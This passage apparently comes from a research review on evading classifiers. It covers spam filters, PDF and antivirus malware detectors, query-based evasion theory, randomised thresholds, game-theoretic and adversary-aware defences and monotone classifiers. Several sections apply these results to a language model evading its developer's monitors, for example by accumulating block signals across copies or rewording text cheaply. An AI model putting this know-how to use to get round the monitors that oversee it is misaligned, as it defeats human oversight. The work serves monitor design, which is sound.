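With words from the shorter search, the attack got 63% of previously blocked spam past the original naive Bayes filter and 99.8% past the original logistic regression filter. With words from the longer search, the figures were 87% and 99.9%.

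They then added the altered messages from one half to the training data, with several copies of each to give them more influence, and tested the retrained filters on the other half. The attack now had almost no effect. The retrained filters blocked between 0.15% less and 1.4% more spam than the original filters had blocked when nobody was attacking. The filters had learned that the added words were no longer a sign of legitimate mail, much as filters had learned about the Habeas poem. Logistic regression had been easier to beat than naive Bayes, but it did about as well after retraining.

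The result depends on the filter adapting faster than the attacker, which Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" is the case. The retrained filters faced the kind of attack that they had just learned from, with words from the same source. A spammer with access to the new filter could repeat the search and find new words, and could save time by testing many words at once. The defender needs to receive some of the new spam, label it correctly and retrain before most of the campaign has arrived. (Retraining on mail that attackers have written also gives them a way to corrupt the training data.)

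### Splitting the message

A filter might instead try to detect the attack itself by looking for lists of unrelated words. Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer could avoid this by copying paragraphs from the internet that contain many good words. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes an experiment by Webb and colleagues in which combining spam with passages of legitimate mail reduced the accuracy of four filters from as high as 98% to between 50% and 75%.

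Jorgensen and colleagues proposed a filter that divides each message into segments and flags the message if any one segment looks like spam. Let xⱼ be the words in segment j. The filter calculates a probability for each segment from its weighted sum, and then combines them:

pⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(t − s(xⱼ)))

P(spam) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − pⱼ)

The second formula gives the chance that at least one segment is spam, if the segments are independent. In the mortgage example, the whole altered message scores 1.8 against a threshold of 2, which gives a probability of 0.45, so a filter that flags anything above 0.5 lets it through. If the advertisement and the added words are separate segments, they score 4.0 and −2.2, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.01. The combined probability is 0.88, so the filter flags the message. Adding more good words would lower the second segment's probability further, but it can't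 lower the first's.

The filter doesn't know which words the spammer added, so Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods of splitting a message into segments. The simplest was to cut the message in half. The best ignored word order and sorted the words into three segments, according to whether each word was typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail or neutral.

The tests used 36,674 messages, split by date into 11 batches. Each filter was trained on one batch and tested on the next, with up to 500 good words added to half of the spam in each test batch. The threshold was set so that 90% of flagged messages were spam.

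| Filter | Detection rate without added words | Detection rate with 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine (another common classifier) | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Logistic regression on message halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression on sorted words | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Half of the spam was unaltered, so a filter that missed every altered message would still detect about 50%. The filter with sorted words lost less than four percentage points, even though its training data contained no altered messages. Adding good words to the training spam also helped the ordinary filters recover much of their loss, but Jorgensen and colleagues warn that this only works if the next attack uses the same words.

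Sorting the words made the filter somewhat less accurate when there was no attack, with an AUROC of 0.946 compared with 0.981 for plain logistic regression. With 500 added words, its AUROC fell to 0.933, while that of plain logistic regression fell to 0.702. A logistic regression that used only words typical of spam was unaffected by the attack, but it never detected more than 72.3% of spam, because innocent words help to distinguish borderline messages.

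A spammer who knows how the filter divides a message can get more spam past some versions of it. Jorgensen and colleagues put three good words before and after every six words of the advertisement, so that both halves contained enough good words to hide the suspicious ones. This lowered the detection rate of the version that cuts messages in half from 67.3% to 50.6%. Rearranging the words has no effect on the version that sorts them.

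That filter catches less spam when the spammer knows more about its features. In the main experiment, only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used. Jorgensen and colleagues also tested an extreme case, in which the spammer knew all the good words among those features and added every one of them to every spam. The filter with sorted words detected 74% of the spam, while the ordinary filters detected less than 6%. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

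Splitting also doesn't help against a spammer who rewrites the advertisement, because no segment then contains the suspicious words. *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (Karlberger et al., 2007) proposed replacing suspicious words with synonyms that the filter scores as less suspicious. Graham had predicted in 2003 that rewriting was the only strategy likely to succeed, but doubted that many spammers would bother. It was hard to sell a mortgage without writing "mortgage", "lenders" or "refinance", and spam-sending software couldn't do the rewriting. Graham wrote, "It would take AI to do that". Language models can now do it, and *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) points out that they are inexpensive to use. Graham's other reason for optimism was that spam in neutral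 language would attract fewer buyers, and cheaper rewriting doesn't change that.

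## How much does an evader need to know about the monitor?

An evader who can submit test items and see which ones the monitor flags needs to know very little else. Without that feedback, an evader who knows generally how such monitors work can still get many items through, but can't tell which ones.

### Finding a cheap item that passes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, set out the general problem behind their good-word experiments. An attacker has an ideal item y, such as the advertisement a spammer would most like to send, and the classifier flags it. The cost of sending a different item x instead is

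a(x) = a₁|x₁ − y₁| + a₂|x₂ − y₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − yₙ|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would cost more than removing most other words. The lowest a(x) among all the items that the classifier passes is the camouflage cost, expressed in terms of features.

The attacker knows the features and the costs, has one item that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can test any others. The attacker succeeds by finding a passing item that costs at most k times the minimum. If there are n features, the number of queries may grow like n or n², but not like 2ⁿ. The attacker doesn't have to learn the whole classifier, because one passing item within that cost limit is enough.

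Some classifiers are hard to search this way. Suppose a classifier passes only two combinations of 50 yes-or-no features, and the attacker starts with the one less useful to it. Each flagged query rules out only the combination it tested, so finding the other could take about a quadrillion queries. A classifier that uses a weighted sum is much easier to search, because each feature has the same weight in every item.

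### Why a flat boundary needs few queries

The boundary of a linear classifier is the flat surface where the score equals the threshold t. If features can take any value, the attacker can get the ideal item across by changing feature i alone, at a cost of

aᵢ(s(y) − t) / |wᵢ|

The most efficient feature to change is the one with the largest |wᵢ|/aᵢ. Changing others as well never reduces the total cost, because they lower the score less for the same cost. To compare the weights, the attacker starts from an item close to the boundary and changes one feature at a time until the verdict flips. Each query can halve the range containing the flip, so ten queries narrow it by a factor of about 1,000. At ten queries per feature, 500 features take roughly 5,000 queries. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can get an attacker as close to the minimum cost as it likes.

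The result for yes-or-no features is closer to word-based monitors, because a writer can't change one property of a text without limit. With these features, the attacker needs a combination of changes. Even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find an item that evades the monitor with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

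The search starts from an item that passes and undoes each difference from the attacker's ideal item, as long as the result still passes. It then tries to replace any two of the remaining changes with a single new one, and repeats both steps until neither works. The final item has at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to pass. If a passing item had fewer than half as many changes, its strongest change would lower the score more than some pair of the attacker's changes combined. The search could have replaced that pair with the single change, so it wouldn't have stopped.

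Lowd and Meek tried this on their spam filters. At least half of the messages they found were within 17% of the minimum cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. They calculated the minimum from the filters' actual weights, so these gaps are also all that an attacker with query access would have gained by knowing the weights. The search typically took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries. It failed to start in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against logistic regression, because swapping words in the message body never changed the verdict. The cost figures exclude these runs.

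### Curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose flagged region or passed region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Suppose the flagged region is convex. The attacker picks an amount of change, C, and tests the 2n items that differ from the ideal one by C in just one of its n features, up or down. Any item whose changes add up to C is a weighted average of these. If the classifier flags all 2n, it must also flag every such item, so the smallest total change that evades it is larger than C. If one of the 2n passes, the smallest change is at most C. The attacker then adjusts C and repeats. If the smallest change is known to lie between 1 and 1,000 units, seven rounds are enough to get within 10% of it, which takes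 at most 7,000 queries with 500 features. The attacker never maps the boundary, which could take exponentially many queries.

The guarantee is much weaker when the convex region is the one the detector passes, as when it passes only items close enough to normal. The number of queries then grows with about the fifth power of the number of features, which is about 31 trillion for 500 features.

The result also depends on the evader's effort adding up feature by feature. If effort is instead the straight-line distance between the original item and the altered one, many small changes can take less effort than one large change, and testing single features reveals little about combinations. With a convex flagged region and 500 features, an evader could then need more than 10³¹ queries to find a change that takes at most twice the minimum effort. Editing a message word by word fits the additive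 formula fairly well. A language model probably fits neither formula, since it can rewrite a whole passage about as easily as replace one word.

### Levels of knowledge

The theory assumes that the attacker knows the features and can test any combination of them. Real evaders may know less, or more.

| What the evader has | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific | Imitate ordinary, harmless items |
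| The type of features | Change the properties that the monitor probably measures |
| A similar monitor, or data to train one | Practise without contacting the real monitor |
| Yes-or-no answers | Search for an item that the real monitor passes |
| Scores | See whether a change helps before the item passes |
| Full weights | Calculate the cheapest change directly |

An evader doesn't always gain these levels of knowledge in this order, because it can get a monitor's outputs without knowing what the monitor measures. Research on malicious PDF files has tested several of these levels.

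In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that estimated how likely a PDF was to be malicious. It used 202 features and 1,000 decision trees, and its developers had published most of the features and one set of training data. Šrndić and Laskov took 100 malicious files, nearly all of which had scored 100%, and inserted content that PDF readers ignore. They could change only about a third of the features. They prepared the files offline and submitted only the finished versions.

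Attackers who knew only some of the features PDFrate used reduced its median score for their files to about 33%. They practised on a substitute, a different type of classifier trained on files they had collected themselves. The substitute was a poor copy that classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. Using PDFrate's own training data and type of classifier reduced the median further, but only to 28%. In both cases, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed if PDFrate had flagged scores above 50%.

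The main handicap for attackers without PDFrate's training data was that they couldn't tell how well they had disguised their files. They practised on the same type of classifier, trained on their own files, and it gave the disguised files a median score of 18%. PDFrate gave the same files 37%. When the attackers trained the practice classifier on PDFrate's real training data, it gave a score of 29% and PDFrate gave 28%.

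*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) studied an attacker who knows nothing about the detector's features and gets only yes-or-no answers from it. The attacker has a program that makes random edits to a file and a test environment that shows whether the malware still works. Because the detector never reveals a score, the attacker measures progress by counting edits. Starting from a flagged file, the attacker counts how many edits it takes for the detector to stop flagging the file and how many it takes for the malware to break. In one example, the malware broke after about 42 edits on average, while the detector kept flagging the file until about the 60th. The attacker keeps the variants with the most favourable gap between the two counts and repeats the process on them until the detector passes a file that still works.

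This method got all 500 malicious files past both PDFrate and a second detector, Hidost, usually after hundreds of queries per file. Stricter thresholds made the search harder. With at most 2,500 queries per file, the method succeeded for 35% of files against the strictest version of PDFrate and 62% against a stricter version of Hidost. An earlier method that used the detectors' scores succeeded for 26% and 50%, so hiding the scores would not have protected either detector. Scores could still be useful to an evader, because Dang and colleagues also used information about how close the malware was to breaking.

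A similar search on text would be slower, or would produce more items that pass but are no longer useful, because it is harder to check whether an edited text still works.

### Why secrecy gives limited protection

Keeping the weights secret gives little protection if the evader can train a good enough substitute. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) tested substitutes trained on 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, to show that even so little data could allow reliable evasion. Those substitutes learned from the target's verdicts, but *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks using PDFs, notes that an attacker doesn't need the verdicts if the substitute's data represent the target's training data well.

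Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved a more general result for evaders who do see verdicts. If a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from labelled examples, an attacker can efficiently learn to copy the trained classifier from enough of its verdicts. The attacker's task is easier in one respect, because the verdicts fit a classifier of that type exactly and the defender's labels may not.

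However, the theorem concerns accuracy on ordinary items. An evader's altered items are unusual, and a copy may be wrong about them even if it is right about nearly everything else. Secrecy can therefore leave the evader unsure whether a particular item will pass, as it did with PDFrate.

### When random answers help

A defender could also make some of the monitor's answers random, but as with spam filters, an attacker can average out the randomness by repeating each query. Switching at random between two monitors has a more lasting effect. If they disagree on a share Δ of items, and the defender uses one of them with probability p, Vorobeychik and Li showed that the attacker's best copy will still be wrong about a share

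Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

of the verdicts, however many it has seen. For two monitors that disagree on 10% of items, a coin flip leaves an error of 5%. The protection shrinks as the monitors improve, because two accurate monitors rarely disagree. In tests on Enron's email, it faded as the defender trained on more data. The best policy was usually an even coin flip against attacks on specific targets, and the more accurate monitor alone against indiscriminate ones.

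Game theory gives a stronger reason to randomise, one that doesn't depend on hiding anything. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio consider an attacker who gains a reward R(v) from an attack v and incurs a penalty c if the defender detects it. The defender loses what the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for false alarms. Both sides know all the rewards and penalties.

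Suppose a malicious app can behave at three levels of aggressiveness, which earn its owner a profit of 1, 2 or 3, and the owner loses 4 in future profit if the app store detects it. If the store always flags level 3, the owner chooses level 2, and if it flags level 2 as well, the owner chooses level 1. The store then catches nobody but still flags honest apps that happen to look aggressive, so it has a reason to relax the threshold again.

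The store can avoid this by choosing its threshold at random. It flags levels 2 and 3 with probability ¼, only level 3 with probability ¼, and nothing with probability ½. It then detects level 2 a quarter of the time and level 3 half the time.

| Behaviour | Reward | Chance of detection | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 2 | ¼ | 2 − 4 × ¼ = 1 |
| Level 3 | 3 | ½ | 3 − 4 × ½ = 1 |

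The owner gains nothing on average from being more aggressive, even if it knows all these probabilities. At equilibrium, the attacker also chooses at random. It uses each attack that the defender sometimes but not always detects with probability

[(1 − q)/q] × (f/c) × P(v)

where q is the chance that a given user is an attacker, f is the cost of a false alarm and P(v) is how often honest users behave in the same way. This makes the thresholds that the defender is mixing equally good, so it has no reason to settle on one.

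Repeated queries can reveal the probabilities, but the owner in this game already knows them. The owner doesn't know which threshold the store will use next, which matters because getting caught carries a heavy penalty. If there were no penalty for failed attempts, the owner could submit ten apps at level 3 and have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one through. Randomness therefore hides a monitor's boundary poorly, but it can deter an evader who has something to lose on each attempt. Dritsoula and colleagues also assume that attackers keep their reward even when caught, and point out that this doesn't hold for spam that a filter blocks before anybody reads it.

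A deployed model that takes the risk of detection into account, and would be investigated after one flag, is more like the app owner than the spammer. Random verdicts are much less effective against evasion learned in training, because the randomness largely averages out over many outputs.

### What a language model would know

A language model may have learned a lot about monitors from its training data, which can include research papers, public word lists and descriptions of guard models. Developers often train monitors on public datasets, so the model and the monitor may have learned similar signs of suspicious text. The model would then know more than an evader who knows only the type of features the monitor uses, but less than one who can practise on a similar monitor. It wouldn't normally know the weights, the threshold or which monitors a particular developer uses.

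The closest measured case is Šrndić and Laskov's offline attack, but the comparison is rough. They optimised each file against a practice classifier, whereas a model that only writes an answer must rely on its general knowledge. An agent that can run code could train a practice classifier, but the developer might notice. On the other hand, Šrndić and Laskov could change only a third of PDFrate's features, while a writer can change almost any word.

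A model that never sees a verdict also gets no signal that it has changed its text enough. It can make more changes than necessary, which may make the text less useful, or make fewer and risk being flagged. Seeing an action blocked would give it a yes-or-no answer, but the searches that defeated PDFrate and Hidost usually needed hundreds of such answers for each file. One conversation is unlikely to provide that many, but they could accumulate if many copies of a model shared their results, or if a developer trained a later model on transcripts showing which actions the monitor had blocked.

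## Can a monitor be designed to expect evasion?

Developers can design a monitor to expect evasion, and in one test on disguised spam this recovered nearly everything a plain filter had lost. But the designer has to predict how evaders will disguise their items, and that prediction depends on the drawbacks of each change for the evader.

### A game between a filter and a spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and a spammer. The owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and can lose much more from a false alarm than from a missed spam. Measuring features may also reduce the owner's payoff, but for email this reduction is almost nothing. The spammer, who can't alter legitimate mail, gains an amount G by getting a message through that the filter would have caught. Each feature the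 spammer changes reduces its payoff, through lost sales as well as effort, and these reductions are added up across features, as in Lowd and Meek's formula.

Each change a spammer makes to a message lowers its score in a naive Bayes filter by a fixed amount. The spammer wants the set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold at the lowest total cost, which is called the camouflage cost.

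| Change | Fall in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 1.6 | 3 |

Changes A and B together lower the score by only 1.8, which isn't enough, and B and C fall just short at 2.4. A and C lower it by 2.6, which is enough, at a cost of 4. Making all three changes also works but costs 5, so the camouflage cost is 4, the lower of the two. A spammer who gains 5 from getting the message through will disguise it and come out 1 ahead, but one who gains only 3 won't, because disguising it would leave them 1 behind.

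Picking the changes that give the best value doesn't work here. A and B lower the score most for their cost, but a spammer who started with them would still need C and would end up paying 5. The task is a form of the knapsack problem, which is usually about packing the most valuable items into a bag without exceeding a weight limit. No known method solves it quickly in every case, so Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to multiples of a small unit and considered one change at a time. If change i lowers the score by gᵢ and costs cᵢ, the lowest cost of achieving a fall of r with the first i changes is

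M(i, r) = min{ M(i − 1, r), cᵢ + M(i − 1, r − gᵢ) }

The first term leaves change i out and the second includes it. With units of 0.1, the example needs at most 75 of these calculations. When every change counts the same, such as one unit per added word, the spammer can simply add the strongest good words first.

### Working back from the disguise

A plain naive Bayes filter compares how common a message's features are in spam and in legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues' adversary-aware filter replaces the figure for spam with an estimate of how often spam will look like this after spammers have disguised it. For a message x′, the new figure is

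P′(x′ | bad) = I(x′) P(x′ | bad) + Σ P(x | bad)

where the sum covers every message x that a spammer would turn into x′. I(x′) is 1 if a spammer whose message already looked like x′ would send it unchanged, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and spammers gain enough to disguise every message of a certain type.

| Version of the message | Share of legitimate mail | Share of spam before disguise | Share of spam after disguise |
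|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 2% | 0% |
| Disguised | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The plain filter passes the disguised version because, in its training data, that version was five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The aware filter flags it because it is now about four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail.

Checking every possible original would take far too long. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the easiest disguise for x, it is also the easiest disguise for any message partway between the two. The filter can therefore find plausible originals by undoing one change at a time. In their tests, counting only the originals a single change away was enough, and the filter took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

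The table also shows a weakness in the aware filter. It is designed on the assumption that all spam will be disguised, so it passes messages that look like undisguised spam. This prevents some false alarms on legitimate messages, but according to the formula, it would also let through spam that the sender hadn't disguised. The owner could run the plain filter as well and flag whatever either one flags, but this would bring the false alarms back. A developer monitoring a language model would need to do something similar, since many bad outputs are mistakes that the model has no reason to disguise.

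Low base rates are another difficulty. If only 1 output in 10,000 were bad, and a disguised version were four times as common among bad outputs as among harmless ones, it would still appear in about 2,500 harmless outputs for every bad one.

### Results on real spam

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 for each word it added or replaced, so it could change up to 20 words. The results below are for the lowest false-positive penalty, which counted a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed spam message.

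| What the spammer did | Spams the plain filter missed | Spams the aware filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Twenty added words were enough to get every spam past the plain filter. The aware filter missed about as many spams as the plain filter did without an attack. In the added-words test, it flagged no legitimate messages, while the plain filter flagged two. Raising the penalty to 1,000 increased the aware filter's misses to 164, but the plain filter missed 165 at that setting even without an attack.

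The recovery was so complete partly because the filter used the same gains and costs as the simulated spammer, and the spammer always chose the disguise that the filter predicted. The synonym attack probably did less damage to the plain filter because most words had few synonyms in WordNet, the database of word meanings that supplied them. The aware filter still missed 70 more spams than the plain filter had missed without an attack.

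### Why repeated play went round in circles

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the latest filter and disguised its messages to get past the copy. The filter then adapted to the new disguises. The adapting filter did better than a plain filter in every round, but when the spammer disguised messages by adding words, the adapting filter's performance alternated between two levels without settling.

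Suppose a spam filter counts the word "meeting" as evidence that a message is legitimate, so spammers add it to their messages. The filter then finds the word in a lot of spam and stops counting it. Spammers switch to other words, and "meeting" again appears mostly in legitimate mail. The filter starts counting it again, and spammers go back to using it.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that adversarial training of a linear classifier can fail to converge. In its model, each feature has an average of μ in the first class and −μ in the second, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε. Take a feature with μ = 0.3 and ε = 0.5. If its weight is positive, the attacker lowers the first class's average from 0.3 to −0.2. A classifier trained on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight.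 The attacker now does best by raising the average to 0.8, and the next classifier gives the feature a positive weight again. Whenever ε is at least μ, the weight can't keep the same sign for two rounds in a row. With enough such features, and under some further conditions, training never converges.

The same game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. At equilibrium, the classifier gives zero weight to every feature that the attacker can shift that far. A developer can reach it by training each set of weights against the best attack on those weights, rather than against the previous round's attack. Balcan and colleagues' attacker can alter harmless items as well as bad ones, so the result applies only loosely to spam.

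A defender can also reach a stable outcome by choosing thresholds at random, as in the app store example. Dritsoula and colleagues showed that the defender's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of their game, so having several equilibria doesn't hurt the defender. These games don't establish how fast a real filter has to retrain to stay ahead.

### When the evader behaves differently

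Lowd and Meek objected that Dalvi and colleagues' spammer has perfect knowledge of the filter, which real spammers rarely have. Overestimating the spammer's knowledge can weaken the defence, because the aware filter relies on the spammer finding the cheapest disguise. In the earlier example, a cautious spammer who gains 6 could make all three changes for 5 instead of stopping at A and C. The filter would count the original message only towards the version with A and C, so it would underestimate how much spam has all three changes.

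*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who respond to their own estimate of a hidden classifier. Their wrong guesses can make the classifier less accurate than if its owner had published it. In specially constructed cases, hiding the classifier raises its error rate by nearly 100 percentage points.

The assumed costs may also be wrong. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, proved that for any error in the relative costs of changing different features, there is some data on which a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs does no better than chance under the true ones. They constructed this data to be as unfavourable as possible. The experiments in *Strategic Classification* (2015) were more encouraging. The assumed cost function was wrong in two ways, but the classifier built on it still did better than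 a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming.

As a remedy, *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld both propose specifying a range of plausible assumptions about how difficult evasion is, then choosing the classifier that does best under the worst of them. The wider the range, the more ordinary accuracy the defender is likely to give up. The 2021 paper also considers a defender who can use resources to change how difficult evasion is, and who chooses that change and the classifier together.

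Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, used probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. Their filter simulates 1,000 spammers with different gains, costs and beliefs about the filter, and works out the best disguise for each. It then weights each possible original message by the share of simulated spammers who would have turned it into the message that arrived. They tested the filter against spammers who could add at most two words.

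| Collection | Spam the plain filter missed | Spam the probabilistic filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 100% | 5.7% |
| Enron | 100% | 30.5% |
| UCI Spambase | 60.1% | 18.7% |

The probabilistic filter had fewer false positives on all three collections, although the difference on Ling-Spam was negligible (3.9% against 4.0%). On Enron it still wrongly flagged 13.2% of legitimate mail.

In a separate test, Naveiro and colleagues changed what the spammer believed about the filter. A filter built on one fixed assumption became less accurate as the spammer's beliefs moved away from it, while the probabilistic filter's accuracy stayed above 87%. Allowing for uncertainty made the filter worse when the spammer behaved exactly as expected. These spammers were also never far from what the filter allowed for. In the main experiments on one added word, for instance, the filter assumed that the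 spammer's penalty for adding a word was between 0.4 and 0.6, and the true value was 0.5.

### Letting the defender move first

Dalvi and colleagues also assume that the spammer doesn't realise the filter has changed. The spammer disguises messages to get past the old filter, and the new one catches them. A spammer who learned about the new filter could disguise messages to get past that one instead.

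Later models deal with this by having the defender move first. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) makes the filter the leader. Its method looks for the weights that leave the filter with the smallest loss once senders have responded to them. This assumes spammers can see the whole filter, which is pessimistic, since email providers don't publish theirs in full.

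In one version of their model, the solution is a safety margin. A standard support vector machine tries to keep every training message at least 1 unit on the correct side of the boundary. The defender, as leader, instead requires 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for legitimate mail, where κ grows as spam becomes easier to alter. Spam has to score well above the threshold in training because the defender expects it to score lower later.

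Brückner and Scheffer trained their filters on 400 old messages at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections, three of which covered several years. Their best version was significantly better than a standard support vector machine in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against logistic regression, the figures were 57 and 5. On the collection that covered only a few months, most methods did about equally well, and the gap narrowed when the filters had more training data. The results are more realistic than Dalvi and colleagues' in one respect, because the changes in the spam over time were real rather than simulated. But none of the senders had faced these filters, so the tests don't show how the filters would do against spammers who had studied them.

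*A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) describes a leader-follower game by Liu and Chawla in which the spammer moves first and the filter responds, unlike models where the defender leads. Brückner and Scheffer argue that the order should be reversed, because a spammer who reveals its disguise in advance leaves the filter with an ordinary training problem.

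With a language model, either the developer or the model could move first. If the developer uses a monitor's score in training, the monitor is already fixed and the model adapts to it, so the developer moves first. If the developer trains a monitor on a finished model's outputs, the model's writing habits are already set, and the developer has the easier second move. The developer loses this advantage if the model can anticipate the monitor and change how it writes.

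### When rewording is almost free

All of these designs depend on evasion having some downside for the evader. Brückner and Scheffer calculated how many words the senders in their model would add or delete, depending on how large that downside was.

| Relative cost of changing a message | Words changed per spam | Words changed per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
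| 64 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 32.2 | 3.0 |

A fluent language model can reword a passage with very little effort. If each change in the example with changes A, B and C took a tenth as much effort, the easiest disguise would take 0.4 units of effort. Even an evader who gained only 0.5 would use it, so nearly every evader would disguise everything.

The defender can respond by relying less on features that are cheap to change. If changing feature i by one unit costs aᵢ and the evader will spend at most G, a result from Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld implies that the evader can lower a linear score by no more than

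G × maxᵢ ( |wᵢ| / aᵢ )

When a feature takes a tenth as much effort to change, the defender has to cut its weight to a tenth to keep the same limit. As the effort approaches zero, the weight must approach zero too. This agrees with Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium, where features that the attacker can easily shift get no weight. The monitor then loses whatever those features contributed to its accuracy on undisguised text.

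Inferring the original text from the disguised one also gets harder, because a fluent writer has many equally easy ways to reword a text. In the earlier example, all the disguised spam took the same form, which raised that form's share of spam from 0.1% to 2.1%. If spammers instead spread their messages evenly over 100 forms that were equally common to begin with, each form's share of spam would rise only to 0.12%. That is well below its 0.5% share of legitimate mail, so the aware filter would pass them all. The filter would also have many more possible originals to consider. Naveiro and colleagues limited the spammer to one or two added words partly for this reason. Without a limit on changes, their 54 words would allow 2⁵⁴ possible versions of a message, or about 18 quadrillion.

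Fluency removes most of the effort of disguising text, but the disguise may still make the text less useful, just as a spammer would struggle to sell a mortgage without mentioning one. A monitor designed to expect a fluent evader therefore has to rely mainly on features that the evader can't change without making the text less useful.

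## Which features can an evader not cheaply change?

An evader can easily add almost anything to a file or text without breaking it, but often can't remove much. A defender can use this asymmetry by building a monitor whose score never falls when somebody adds material, and by giving weight to features that the harmful function depends on. A commercial antivirus product that did neither failed publicly in 2019.

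### Video game strings in malware

BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance sold an antivirus program that used a neural network to score files from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). The Australian security company Skylight Cyber took the program apart and found that it used about 7,000 features (*Cylance, I Kill You!*, 2019).

Skylight Cyber's researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the programs on the product's built-in list of trusted software. They gave up because this meant matching thousands of features, some of which were very hard to change. Reducing the number of sections in a program, for example, takes different work for every program. But many other features depended only on which text strings the file contained. The trusted list included the video game Rocket League, so the researchers copied its strings and appended them to malicious files. The malware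 never uses these strings, so it runs exactly as before. This raised the score of Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, from −852 to 999.

This is a good-word attack applied to software instead of email. When the researchers pasted in the strings several times, 88.54% of 384 malicious files passed as harmless. SecurityWeek reported a success rate of over 83% for the same number of files, and Cylance found a rate of 50% in its internal tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Even at 50%, an attacker with no special skill could disguise a malicious program without rewriting it.

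BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and announced three changes. The product would detect tampering with features before it affected the score, the model would detect when certain features had too much influence, and BlackBerry would remove the features that were easiest to tamper with. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs, a testing company, checked the fix at BlackBerry's request using the original technique and some others, and that the updated product detected every modified file. The day after that announcement, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

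The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings from working, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view on attacks against image classifiers, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes tampering harder. Removing the features that are easiest to tamper with is sensible, but a defender still needs a way to tell which of the others are safe.

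### Classifiers whose suspicion can only rise

A monotone classifier is one whose suspicion can only rise when features are added. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature is at least as large in x′ as in x. The classifier f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). A weighted sum has this property if none of its weights are negative, and the proof takes two lines:

s(x′) − s(x) = w₁(x′₁ − x₁) + … + wₙ(x′ₙ − xₙ) ≥ 0, because every term is a product of two numbers that are zero or more.

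If the monitor flags x, then s(x′) ≥ s(x) > t, so it flags x′ as well.

The earlier mortgage advertisement scored 4.0 until the spammer added "meeting" and "thanks", which had negative weights. Without negative weights, the advertisement scores at least 4.0 whatever the spammer adds, even if the spammer knows every weight and can test as many messages as it likes.

The proof assumes that adding material to an item never lowers any of its features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that this rules out some common measurements. A program's readable strings may be hard to remove, but if the feature is the proportion of those strings made up of a certain character, an attacker can lower it by adding strings that don't contain the character. Averages have the same problem, but counts don't, because adding material never lowers them.

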